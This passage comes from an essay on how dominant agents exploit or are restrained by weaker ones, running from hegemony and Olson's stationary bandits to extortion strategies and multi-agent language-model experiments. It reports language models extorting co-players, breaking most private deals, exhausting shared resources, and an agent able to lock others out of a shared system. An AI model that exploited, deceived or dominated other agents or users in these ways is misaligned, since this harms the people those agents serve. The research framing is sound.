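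Keohane explains why a state might agree to such terms. A state that joins an arrangement freely should expect to be at least as well off inside as outside, but a powerful state can make staying outside worse before the bargaining begins. If the hegemon in the example can credibly threaten each small state with a loss of 10 for refusing, then paying 25 and ending up with −5 is better than refusing. The small states agree willingly, but they are still worse off than if nobody had proposed the good.

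Keohane's own example is the American treatment of Britain during and after the Second World War. The United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its own grip on Middle Eastern oil, so Britain had more to lose by resisting American plans for the world economy. Keohane thought the resulting monetary and trade arrangements benefited everyone by the standards of liberal economics, but some of the British who accepted them saw them as a necessary sacrifice. Keohane also warned that an arrangement that suits its members can hurt outsiders, as a cartel hurts its customers.

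States may also care about their gains relative to others'. If a deal gives one state an extra 10 and its enemy an extra 30, both gain on paper, but the first state may have good reason to refuse. Webb and Krasner note that Kindleberger's approach assumes a shared interest in openness, whereas Gilpin and Krasner's allows that states may reject a profitable deal because it would strengthen a rival. Gowa considered the neglect of this kind of politics the theory's most serious flaw, worse than the assumptions its critics had attacked.

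### A repeated game among unequal states

Snidal and Keohane showed that cooperation can survive without a hegemon. The repeated game that Stone and colleagues modelled also explains why a stronger leader ends up with fewer contributors. Each state enjoys the whole of the good, and every member of the coalition gives up the same amount to contribute, but a larger state produces more with it. "Size" here is closer to capability than to stake. Even the largest state would lose by contributing alone, so the group isn't privileged, and any cooperation depends on what happens to a state that stops contributing.

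Suppose each member gives up 10 a round to contribute, and that every member receives 9 from the leader's contribution, 7 from a medium-sized state's and 1 from a small state's. When all three contribute, each receives 17 and so gains 7. If one stops, everyone suspends cooperation for a round, and each member loses that gain of 7. The medium-sized state would keep 10 by stopping but lose the 7 it produces. Its gain of 3 is less than the 7 it would lose in the suspension, so it keeps contributing. The small state would keep 10 and lose only 1. Its gain of 9 is more than the 7 it would lose, so it stops contributing and free-rides.

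If the leader demands more effort, the burden rises faster than the output, and a state has to be larger to gain from membership. The leader therefore has to trade the number of members against the effort it demands of each. In one of the paper's examples, with six states, the leader did best by leaving out the smallest. It could then demand more of the other five, and the total amount of the good rose from 23.79 to 25.12.

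The leader must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Suspending cooperation hurts everyone, including the leader, which could instead let the defector go and continue with the others. Suppose the leader gains 100 a round from the coalition, a suspension lasts three rounds, and each round matters 95% as much as the one before. Suspension is then worthwhile for the leader only if the defector's contribution is at least 14.3 a round, so a state that contributes 10 can stop without fear of punishment. The more the leader gains from the rest of the coalition, the more states contribute too little to be worth punishing. This is a formal version of Olson and Zeckhauser's point about a large ally's threats.

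The general pattern depends on how the other states vary in size, so Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of random worlds. Where small states were common, replacing the smallest leader with the largest raised the effort demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 and reduced the coalition's share of the other states' combined size from 44% to 32%. With fewer and more evenly sized states, effort rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the share fell from 62% to 54%.

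A leader can avoid the problem by paying to exclude non-contributors. In the model, every state then contributes, because outsiders get nothing. Stone and colleagues find that for any given cost of exclusion, leaders above a certain size prefer to exclude. This contradicts Krasner's claim that a dominant state favours an open system. Small states can no longer free-ride, and whether they end up worse off depends on how much more of the good the larger coalition produces.

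Another solution is to build an institution that detects free-riders sooner. Stone and colleagues model this by letting states respond every round instead of every second round, which reduces the gains from free-riding and brings in smaller contributors. If exclusion is too burdensome, only leaders above a certain size will build such an institution. This agrees with the older claim that hegemons build institutions, but here the large leader builds one because it is so bad at holding a coalition together without it. Stone and colleagues conclude that scholars should have been trying to explain cooperation under a very strong hegemon, since their model easily explains cooperation after a hegemon's decline.

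Much of this depends on the assumption that every member puts in the same effort. Stone and colleagues defend it as realistic, since international agreements tend to use general rules, such as equal percentage cuts in tariffs, and haggling over individual quotas is slow. They acknowledge that if the leader could set a separate quota for each state, the best arrangement would include everyone and the leader would gain more. An AI agent that can negotiate quickly and easily with each of the others may be able to set such quotas. It could ask a little of the weakest agents and a lot of the strongest, and would then have no reason to leave any out.

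## When taking pays better than providing

A coercive hegemon makes others contribute to a good that they also enjoy. A strong agent can go further and take what the others produce. Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that self-interest alone can lead such an agent to limit what it takes, and even to provide public goods, as long as it expects to keep taking from the same people.

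### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the bandits, even though he stole from them all the time and the bandits soon moved on. Olson argued that a "stationary bandit" with a monopoly on theft has a reason to take only part of what people produce, because they produce more if they can keep the rest. A "roving bandit" has no such reason, because another bandit will take whatever is left.

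In a simple version, people produce 100(1 − t) when bandits take a share t of their output. A single bandit collects 100t(1 − t), which is highest at t = 1/2. Output is then 50, and the bandit and the producers get 25 each. If four bandits take from the same people, each ignores the losses it causes the other three and takes a fifth of output. Output falls to 20, of which the bandits collect 16 in total and the producers keep 4. Bandits as a group and producers both get more when there is only one bandit.

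A ruler may also own part of the economy. If it owns a share s of production, it receives the tax plus its share of what remains after tax:

100(1 − t) × [t + s(1 − t)]

This is highest when

t = (1 − 2s) / (2(1 − s))

| Ruler's share of production | Best tax rate | Output | Ruler's income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
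| 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Once the ruler owns half of production, it loses more from lower output than it gains from any tax. Olson called such a large stake an encompassing interest. The ruler receives half of total income in every row because of the simple form of the output function, so we can't tell from its share alone whether it takes that income from others or owns it. In the first row, it takes half from people who produced everything, while in the last row it only keeps what it owns.

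Under Olson's general rule, a ruler stops taking when one more dollar taken would reduce total output, in dollars, by the reciprocal of the ruler's share of total income. A ruler that receives half of all income stops when taking one more dollar would cost the economy two. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income can profitably keep taking until the economy loses a hundred dollars for every dollar the lobby gains. The most destructive taker is therefore one with a lot of power and almost no stake in what others produce.

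McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized the argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They proved that a ruling majority that earns market income takes less than an autocrat would. If it earns a large enough share of all market income, it takes nothing for itself, like the ruler in the last row. They called a stake this large a "super-encompassing" interest.

### Public goods from a thief

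An autocrat in this model also buys public goods, such as roads or courts, because they raise the output it taxes. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) restates the rule that a ruler with tax rate T keeps buying public goods until one more unit, which costs 1, adds only 1/T to output.

Suppose, for example, that output is 20√G × (1 − t), where G is the amount of the public good and t is the tax rate. A ruler who owns no production still sets the tax at one half, and then buys 6.25 units of the good. The last unit raises output by 2, of which the ruler collects 1. Output is 25. The ruler collects 12.5, spends 6.25 and keeps 6.25, while its subjects keep 12.5. They would have produced nothing without the public good, so they are much better off than with no provider.

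The ruler still provides little of the public good. In the earlier voluntary example, where the good was also worth 20√q, one of four equal agents bought 6.25 units on its own. An autocrat with a monopoly on force buys no more than that. It receives half of the output, and its tax has already cut output in half, so it behaves like an agent with a one-quarter stake.

Azfar and McGuire show that the subjects won't fill the gap by taxing themselves. If the subjects in the example raise 1 more in tax, the higher rate reduces output by 2. Spending the money on the public good raises output by 2, so output is unchanged and the subjects have lost the 1 they paid. Azfar and McGuire conclude that a democratic local government under an autocrat would choose to do nothing, even if it were free to tax and spend as it liked. The strong party's taking can therefore remove the weaker parties' reason to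 provide for themselves.

### How a short horizon restores full seizure

The stationary bandit limits its tax only if it values future revenue enough. Suppose people have produced 50, expecting a tax of one half. The ruler could seize all 50 instead of 25, but if people then stop producing because they no longer trust it, it loses 25 in every later year. If each year matters δ times as much as the one before, keeping to the tax is worth 25/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 50 only if δ is at least one half. A ruler with less than an even chance of surviving each year therefore does better by taking everything, and people who expect this will produce nothing.

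A ruler needs a longer horizon to gain more from taxing long-lived property than from seizing it. A mill worth 100 that yields 10 a year in tax is worth seizing for any ruler who expects to last less than ten years. Olson thought this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that it helped explain the appeal of dynasties. An autocrat can promise not to seize property, but by definition there is no court above it to enforce the promise.

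Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, points out that McGuire and Olson's model is static and contains no argument about time horizons. He credits Grossman and Noh (1994) with a formal model in which a ruler who overtaxes and neglects public goods is more likely to face a successful revolt. Predatory rule can thus shorten the ruler's horizon, which makes predation more attractive.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a different objection, that real stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson allowed for rulers who spend their takings on armies and prestige, but he assumed they would look after the source of those takings. A ruler who wants something else, or who plans badly, may not. Some language models given the position of "king" over a shared resource have exhausted it.

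Olson also disliked the phrase "predatory state". He compared the stationary bandit to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. The comparison is fair if the alternative is anarchy. But Olson thought that small groups can normally keep the peace by agreement, and in the first example producers who did so would have 100 instead of 25. Nadia's group of four is small enough to do this, so her agent couldn't justify taking half of the tokens by claiming that the others would otherwise have descended into chaos. That excuse would be more plausible among thousands of agents.

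### When the ruler is better at taking

McGuire and Olson's ruler picks a tax rate and sticks to it. Skaperdas doubts that producers would believe a ruler who promised a lower rate than he could extract by force. In his model, producers defend themselves against the ruler as they would against bandits, and each divides the day between producing output and guarding it. Someone who spends a share x of the day on defence produces 1 − x and keeps a share x of that, so the best choice is x = 1/2, which leaves the producer with 1/4 of what a full day's work would produce.

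In an anarchy of 100 people, half are producers and half are bandits, and each person ends up with 1/4 unit of output. A ruler can then hire 20 guards to drive out the bandits. The other 80 people now produce, and total output rises from 25 to 40. But producers can keep no more from the ruler than they could from the bandits, so the ruler receives the entire increase.

| Situation | Output | Rulers' gain | Everyone else's gain |
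|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | 25 | – | 25 |
| One ruler, no better at taking than bandits | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| One ruler, better at taking than bandits | 30 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| Four rulers who fight over the producers | 25 | 0 | 25 |

In the third row, producers can keep a share of only x² from the ruler. They spend two-thirds of the day on defence instead of half, and each keeps 4/27, or about 0.15. The ruler's superior ability to take brings it an extra 0.2 and leaves everyone else with 10.2 less in total. Total output is still higher than in anarchy, so the ruler would seem beneficial if judged by that total alone. The ruler also has no reason to limit its ability to take, since it gets 15.2 with the superior ability and 15 without it.

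In the last row, the profits of ruling attract rivals. The rulers hire warriors to fight one another over producers, and if warriors are effective enough, four rulers waste the whole gain. No bandits are left, but half of the population are now guards or warriors. This is Olson's argument for a monopoly on theft, except that Skaperdas's producers gain nothing from the monopoly.

### The paradox of power

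The weak can sometimes do surprisingly well when they fight back. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the "paradox of power" in 1991. In his model, two sides divide their resources between producing and fighting. Their output goes into a common pot, and in the simplest case each side's share equals its share of the total fighting effort.

If one side has resources of 60 and the other 40, each puts 25 into fighting, which is a larger fraction of the weaker side's resources. The stronger side produces 35 and the weaker 15, and they split the total of 50 equally. Moving one unit from production to fighting shrinks the total by one, and each side bears that loss in proportion to its share. The side with the smaller share therefore loses less by fighting, so it fights harder until the shares are equal.

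Under the paradox, the weaker side's relative position improves even when its income falls. With 40 against 60, both sides end up with 25, though they could have had 40 and 60 in peace. Only a very weak side ends up with more than it would have had in peace. With 10 against 90, it puts everything into fighting and gets about 22, while the stronger side gets about 47. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox in the laboratory and found support for it.

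All this assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. In the next table, the resources stay at 60 and 40, but the stronger side's effort is more effective.

| Stronger side's advantage per unit of effort | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side's income | Weaker side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 times | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
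| 9 times | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |

The weaker side makes up for part of its disadvantage by fighting harder, so a ninefold advantage in technology gives the stronger side only three times the income. But at a sixteenfold advantage, the weaker side is already putting all 40 units of its resources into fighting, so it can't fight any harder if the gap grows.

The protection also fails in a more decisive contest, where a small lead in effort wins most of the pot. If shares depend on the fourth power of effort, 30 against 20 wins 84% of the pot instead of 60%. A side with 40 can just match a side with 60, but both end up with only 10. A side with 30 can't keep up with one that has 70, and gets about 9 to the other's 23. Skaperdas suggests that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman legion similarly made conflict more effective, which favoured large autocratic states and made it harder for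 self-governing ones to survive.

Among AI agents, both protections may be weak. If an agent can lock the others out of a shared system with one command, using force takes little effort and the contest is nearly all-or-nothing.

### Extortion by skill alone

A player can also exploit another without any force, and under rules that treat both alike. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a way to do this in the repeated prisoners' dilemma. In their numerical examples, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the one it exploits gets 0. By choosing its strategy carefully, player X can force the long-run average scores to satisfy

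s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Here P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, X gains three points above P for every point Y gains above P, whatever Y does.

X only has to remember the previous round. After each round, it calculates (its own payoff − 1) − 3 × (Y's payoff − 1), which measures how far the round departed from the relation X is meant to enforce. It then divides that number by 26. If X has just cooperated, its chance of cooperating next is 1 plus the result, and if it has just defected, its chance is the result itself.

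| Previous round | X's payoff | Y's payoff | Departure from the relation | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 85% |
| Only X cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 50% |
| Only Y cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 27% |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Over a long game, X's rate of cooperation settles, so the upward and downward shifts must cancel out. The departures are proportional to the shifts, so they cancel out too, and the relation holds on average. The calculation doesn't depend on Y's strategy, so Y can't escape the relation by playing differently. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory doesn't help Y either.

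Y can still choose how much both of them earn. If it always defects, both soon end up with 1 a round. If it always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so Y earns about 1.91 a round and X about 3.73. A Y that cares only about its own score should therefore always cooperate, even though that makes X richer still.

The total in this example is 5.64 a round, close to the 6 that two full cooperators would earn, so almost all of the harm comes from how the total is divided. Compared with fair cooperation, Y loses 1.09 and X gains 0.73. X also faces a limit like the stationary bandit's, because a larger χ raises X's payoff, up to 4.33, as long as Y gives in, but Y's reward for giving in shrinks towards zero.

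Press and Dyson simulated a Y that improved its score by small steps while X kept to χ = 5. In every run they tried, Y learned to cooperate fully, ending with a score of about 1.59 against X's 3.94. A Y with a "theory of mind", meaning that it realises X might change its strategy in response, can instead refuse to cooperate, hurting both players, in the hope of better terms. This works only if X is paying attention, because if X has fixed its strategy and no longer responds, Y loses points by refusing and gains nothing.

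### Why extortion often fails

An extortioner does well against partners who give in, but badly against other extortioners. Two extortioners end up defecting forever and earn 1 each. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In a population of 50 extortioners and 50 tit-for-tat players who all play one another, the extortioners average 1 and the tit-for-tat players about 2, so extortion dies out if successful strategies spread.

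*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) showed that extortion is not stable in evolving populations and gives way to less coercive strategies. It can survive if extortioners recognise one another, since they can then cooperate among themselves and exploit the rest. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart, 2013) found that related "generous" strategies, which forgive partners who defect, do well in all but the smallest populations. Very small populations favour extortioners because beating a partner matters more there than scoring well, and an extortioner never scores less than its partner.

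These results are less reassuring when one agent is dominant. Extortion fails in large populations because extortioners keep meeting each other and partners who won't be exploited. A single extortioner among compliant partners meets neither, and selection won't necessarily replace it.

A partner can also refuse unequal terms, as "unbending" strategies do in *Outlearning extortioners*. If Y cooperates fully when χ is at most 1.5 and always defects otherwise, X earns 1 at χ = 3. At χ = 1.5, X earns 3.31 and Y earns 2.54. An extortioner that learns from experience will lower its demand, because Y's strategy is fixed and only X adapts.

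People don't always refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits Press and Dyson's theory, since there is little point in punishing an opponent you expect never to change.

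### Learners that extort and are extorted

AI systems that learn from experience resemble Press and Dyson's easily led Y. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained small neural networks against many fixed strategies. This taught the networks to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

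When Weis and colleagues trained two such extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative. Press and Dyson's extortioners would have been stuck in mutual defection, but these kept learning, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. The ability to extort can therefore lead to cooperation when both sides have it and to exploitation when only one does. Networks that learned only against each other, and never against fixed strategies, ended up defecting.

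*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports a more extreme result with a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Both players used this model, but one learned after every game of twenty rounds, while the other, the "shaper", learned only after every five games and could see a tally of everything that happened in them. Two ordinary learners each earned 1.00 per round. When an ordinary learner played a shaper, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10, although the learner would have earned at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first reduced its cooperation to a level that kept its opponent cooperating, held it there, and then slowly stopped cooperating altogether. The tally alone didn't produce this effect.

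The same method helped both players in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the stag but each is safer hunting hares alone. Average earnings rose from 1.30 to 3.96 for each player. The shaper was just as selfish as before, but in this game its own best result required the other player to do well. These experiments used a single small model that could only choose between two symbols. Larger models that can talk might be better at shaping others, or at noticing that someone is shaping them.

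### What restrains a taker

A long horizon restrains a ruler whose position is safe, but it can have the opposite effect on a ruler with rivals. Skaperdas cites models in which winning a fight brings a lasting advantage, so caring more about the future makes the fighting worse. Extortion also needs time, because the victim has to learn that giving in is better than resisting. An agent that expects to deal with Omar's agent every night for a year has less reason to take everything tonight, but more opportunity to train Omar's agent to accept bad terms.

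A dominant agent's stake in the others' output mainly protects total output and doesn't require the agent to share equally. It gives a ruler a reason not to ruin its subjects. Similarly, an extortioner that earns three points for every one its victim gains benefits when the victim does well. Only a very large stake, such as half of production in the tax example, makes taking pointless.

How easy it is to take affects the division more directly. When taking became easier in Skaperdas's model, the producers lost two-fifths of their income. The ruler barely gained, because the producers spent more time on defence.

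Victims also adapt. They can limit what a tax collector takes by producing less, and what an invader wins by fighting harder. But an extortioner needs a victim that simply moves towards whatever benefits it most at the moment. Omar's agent would be better protected if it could turn down a bad deal even when refusing left it worse off, and if Nadia's agent knew that it would.

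## How weaker agents can restrain a dominant one

A weaker agent can refuse a bad deal more easily if it has an alternative or if others refuse with it. Binding rules can also stop the stronger agent from demanding such a deal. Exit, coalitions and binding rules have all restrained powerful people and states at times, but each fails under fairly predictable conditions.

### Leaving for another partner

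Suppose Omar's agent can produce 20 by working with Nadia's stronger agent, or 12 by working with an equal, with each keeping 6. Nadia's agent then has to leave Omar's at least 6 and can keep the other 14. Omar's agent gets none of the extra 8 that the stronger partner adds, but it is no worse off than among equals, so this isn't predation. If Omar's agent would lose 4 by changing partners, however, Nadia's agent can leave it only 2, taking 4 that it would have kept among equals. If there were a rival as capable as Nadia's agent, the two would bid against each other, and Omar's agent could end up with most of the 20.

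Exit is therefore weakest against a truly dominant agent, since no other agent offers a close substitute. It also helps little when agents share a resource they can't take with them. Omar's agent can leave the token budget only by giving up its tokens, which would benefit Nadia's agent.

To restrain a dominant agent, a weaker one also has to know that it is getting a bad deal. The losers in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't know they were. Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Who governs the swarm?* that they couldn't compare the deal they got with the one they might have got.

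Frequent changes of partner can also undermine cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas. Models that kept meeting the same partner achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. Models that changed partners every round achieved 32% at most, even though they could look up how each new partner had behaved. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Because partners changed at random, the experiment didn't fully test exit. An agent that could choose whom to leave might do better. But in a market where everyone can leave, cheats can also move on, like Olson's roving bandits.

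### Joining forces

Nadia's dominant agent may lose little if only Omar's agent leaves. It would have more trouble if Viktor's and Rosa's agents refused to cooperate at the same time.

In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) argued that for most of prehistory, people joined together to restrain those who tried to dominate them. In his account, people tend to dominate others when they can, but resent being dominated. Members of a hunting band who are too weak to resist a bully alone therefore form a large coalition against him. Boehm called the result a "bizarre type of political hierarchy", in which the weak dominate the strong. They have to keep doing so because there are always people who would dominate them if they could.

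According to *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, coalitions of weaker people intimidated, expelled or even killed domineering men, probably helped by language and better weapons. Apes also form coalitions against dominant individuals, but *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes these as typically small and short-lived. It argues that greater intelligence let people attract allies, remember past conflicts and hold bigger coalitions together.

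Boehm thought that people were basically egalitarian until about twelve thousand years ago, and that coalitions of weaker members could restrain a dominant one as long as bands stayed mobile. The ability to leave may also have helped, since people who own little and move often can get away from a bully. From about five thousand years ago, more and more people lived in chiefdoms with hereditary leaders, and some chiefdoms grew into despotic states.

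The evidence for this history is indirect. Boehm inferred prehistoric politics partly from modern foragers and apes, and acknowledged that this involved speculation. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites signs of inequality, including slavery, on the Pacific Northwest coast as a challenge to the view that unequal societies were rare. Boehm also noted that equality among foragers often applies more to men than to women, so a coalition that restrains the strongest can still exclude some of the weak.

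In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) applied Boehm's idea to AI, proposing that many AIs with different goals band together, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing too much control. He called this coalition an AI "Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign to whom people hand over their power in return for protection.

Hendrycks acknowledged that a Leviathan, a coalition of AIs, works only while no agent is stronger than all the rest combined. He thought this condition might well fail, because power is often very concentrated. Weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one, but weaker agents may have no equivalent against an AI with few vulnerabilities. The coalition could also turn against people, so he didn't want it to be fully independent of them. Even so, he found it plausible that a group of AIs with different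 goals would be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

Meeting his condition isn't enough, because bribery or free-riding can still break the coalition. Suppose one agent has a strength of 5 and three others have 2 each. The three outmatch it by 6 to 5 only if all of them take part, so the dominant agent can break the coalition by bribing one member. If it instead faces nine agents with a strength of 1 each, any six are enough, and it has to bribe at least four. But restraining a dominant agent is a public good, so a coalition with members to spare is exposed to free-riding, since each member can hope the others will manage without it.

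Weaker agents' strength may not add up when they work together. For example, three copies of a model that can't see through a trick probably won't see through it together.

### Accepting limits in return for consent

Sometimes the strong party has reasons to restrain itself. In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) asked what a state should do with the power it gains by winning a major war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and the victor can calm those fears by accepting rules that also limit its own actions.

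Ikenberry wrote that such rules "limit the returns to power". A state that gains an advantage can't use it to take everything, so the others can accept a loss without risking permanent subjection. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, took this to mean that might should not make right. The victor also gains a lasting order by giving up some short-term benefits.

Suppose a victor expects to stay ahead for five years. Binding rules let the two sides spend less on guarding against each other, so there is more to share. The table gives each side's yearly gain.

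| Arrangement | Victor, years 1–5 | Victor, later years | Weaker side, years 1–5 | Weaker side, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination until the victor declines | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Binding rules | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under the rules, the victor gets 25 less in total over the first five years and 10 more each year after that, so it comes out ahead in the eighth year. The weaker side is better off from the start. But if the victor expected to keep its lead, it would choose to dominate, because that would bring it 30 a year instead of 25. Ikenberry expected greater inequality to make these bargains easier, because the strong state has more to offer and the others have more to fear. In this example, that holds only if the strong state also thinks its lead is temporary.

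The obvious objection is that the victor can break the rules whenever it likes, for example by taking 30 instead of 25 in any of the first five years. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Schweller doubted that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. Ikenberry thought that democracies could bind themselves more credibly than other states, and that institutions become harder to replace as ties between members grow. He also acknowledged that the United States after 1945 tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible. In *Reflections on After victory* (2019), he returned to his argument and cited the Iraq War as one of the developments that count against it.

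Rules are more convincing when the dominant agent would lose a lot by breaking them. The victor in the example could give a third party a deposit of more than 25, which it would lose if it broke the rules. It would then never gain by cheating during the five years. Keohane's point about institutions also helps, since clear rules and small groups make cheating easier to spot. Software allows a more direct method. Nadia's agent could give up its permission to stop other users' jobs by asking the provider to remove it. The other agents would no longer have to trust its intentions, but they would have to trust the provider and hope that the agent can't find a way around the restriction.

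### Language models under an elected manager

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate better when one of them has power over the rest. In each of 20 rounds, five agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. But a contributed token returns only 0.32 to the agent that gave it, so each agent earns more by keeping its tokens.

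In some versions, one agent serves as manager. It alone sees what each agent contributed, and it can spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine takes 3 tokens from another agent, and each token spent on a reward gives another agent 3. In the elected version, the agents vote for a manager every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages.

An agent gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. The manager can cancel that gain by spending about 4.5 tokens on a fine, and it earns 6.4 more if the free-rider then contributes everything, so the fine can pay for itself within a round. The budget can cancel the gains of two complete free-riders but not three.

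Seyedin and colleagues used six models from different companies, most of them from 2024 or 2025. In mixed groups with an elected manager, agents contributed more than zero tokens, which counted as cooperating, 99–100% of the time. Average contributions were also high, between 14.85 and 19.85 tokens. Qwen Plus contributed about 19 tokens in a mixed group with a manager, but nothing when it played only with copies of itself, without a manager or messages.

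Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by 0.5 points in the one that didn't. When Qwen and Grok 3 were both present, their contributions fell towards zero by the last round, so these groups were cooperating less at the end than their averages suggest.

Seyedin and colleagues concluded that peers can contain one defector but not two. Four Claude agents did restrain a single Qwen agent without a manager, with 99.5% cooperation. But in the mix that left out Grok, Qwen was also the only habitual defector, and cooperation still fell by 13.5 points. Claude may have been better than the other models at handling Qwen, but it's hard to tell because Seyedin and colleagues ran each group without a manager only twice and give no margins of error.

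The manager in this game can't take much for itself. Fines destroy tokens rather than transferring them to the manager, and its salary, if it has one, is fixed. The results are good evidence that a strong agent with narrow powers can help a group, but they provide little evidence about one that can also enrich itself.

The agents rarely voted the manager out. Groups made up of a single model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Challengers usually split the vote. In a group of five, an incumbent can win with its own vote and one other if the remaining three go to different candidates. The agents may also have had little reason to replace the manager, since nearly everyone was cooperating anyway and a challenger in a single-model group is another copy of the incumbent. With so few removals, the study offers little evidence of voters restraining a bad manager.

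A coalition against a manager would also depend on agents keeping their promises to one another. When the manager's job paid 5 tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o made private deals to win or keep it. Agents fulfilled only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace across all their experiments.

### Contracts, mediators and weaker models

Tewolde and colleagues tested rules that need no manager. In their prisoners' dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A contract could, for example, make every defector pay the other player 2. Each player would then get 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other did.

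A mediator chooses for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. It might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Nobody can lose by delegating to such a mediator, because it protects each player from a partner who does not delegate.

Each model had to design and propose a contract or a mediator. The models then voted on the proposals and played under the winning one. In the table, 0% is what a model earns when everyone defects, and 100% is what it earns when everyone cooperates.

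| Arrangement | Average | Highest-earning model | Lowest-earning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | GPT-5.2, 14% | GPT-4o, −13% |
| Same partner every round | 59% | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 65% | GPT-4o, 50% |
| New partners, short record of behaviour | 32% | Qwen3-30B, 40% | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 20% |
| New partners, detailed record | 23% | Qwen3-30B, 32% | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 9% |
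| Mediator | 70% | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, 87% | GPT-4o, 24% |
| Contract | 80% | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 114% | GPT-4o, 45% |

Contracts produced the highest total but also the widest gap between models. A model can earn more than 100% by receiving payments or by defecting against a partner that cooperates. Playing repeatedly with the same partner produced a smaller total but divided it far more evenly. The best rule for the group may therefore not be the best for its weakest members, though GPT-4o earned about the same under contracts as under repetition, within the margins of error.

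GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the weakest models overall, often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable". Both models had less trouble with contracts, which they only had to accept. But in the stag hunt, contracts were the only arrangement that didn't solve the problem for them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts could be too complicated for weaker models, especially in harder games.

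One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. So a capable agent can provide good rules for the whole group, much as Olson's large member provides a public good. But an agent that can't judge a contract has to rely on whoever wrote it.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. Cooperation rose to nearly 100% with repetition, mediators and contracts. In one run, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were among the models that died out, so their users would have had to switch models to benefit from the rise in total earnings.

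### Equal budgets for unequal agents

Market designers could also try to offset differences between agents by giving their users equal resources. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a special currency. Their agents would then bid in auctions for things like computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, under whose "envy test" a division is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own.

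In Nadia's group, each researcher might get 100 credits to bid for tokens and for places in tonight's queue. Omar could spend most of his on one urgent job, while Rosa saves hers for tomorrow. Nadia's agent couldn't simply outspend the others, and all four would have to weigh each job against what they would give up to run it.

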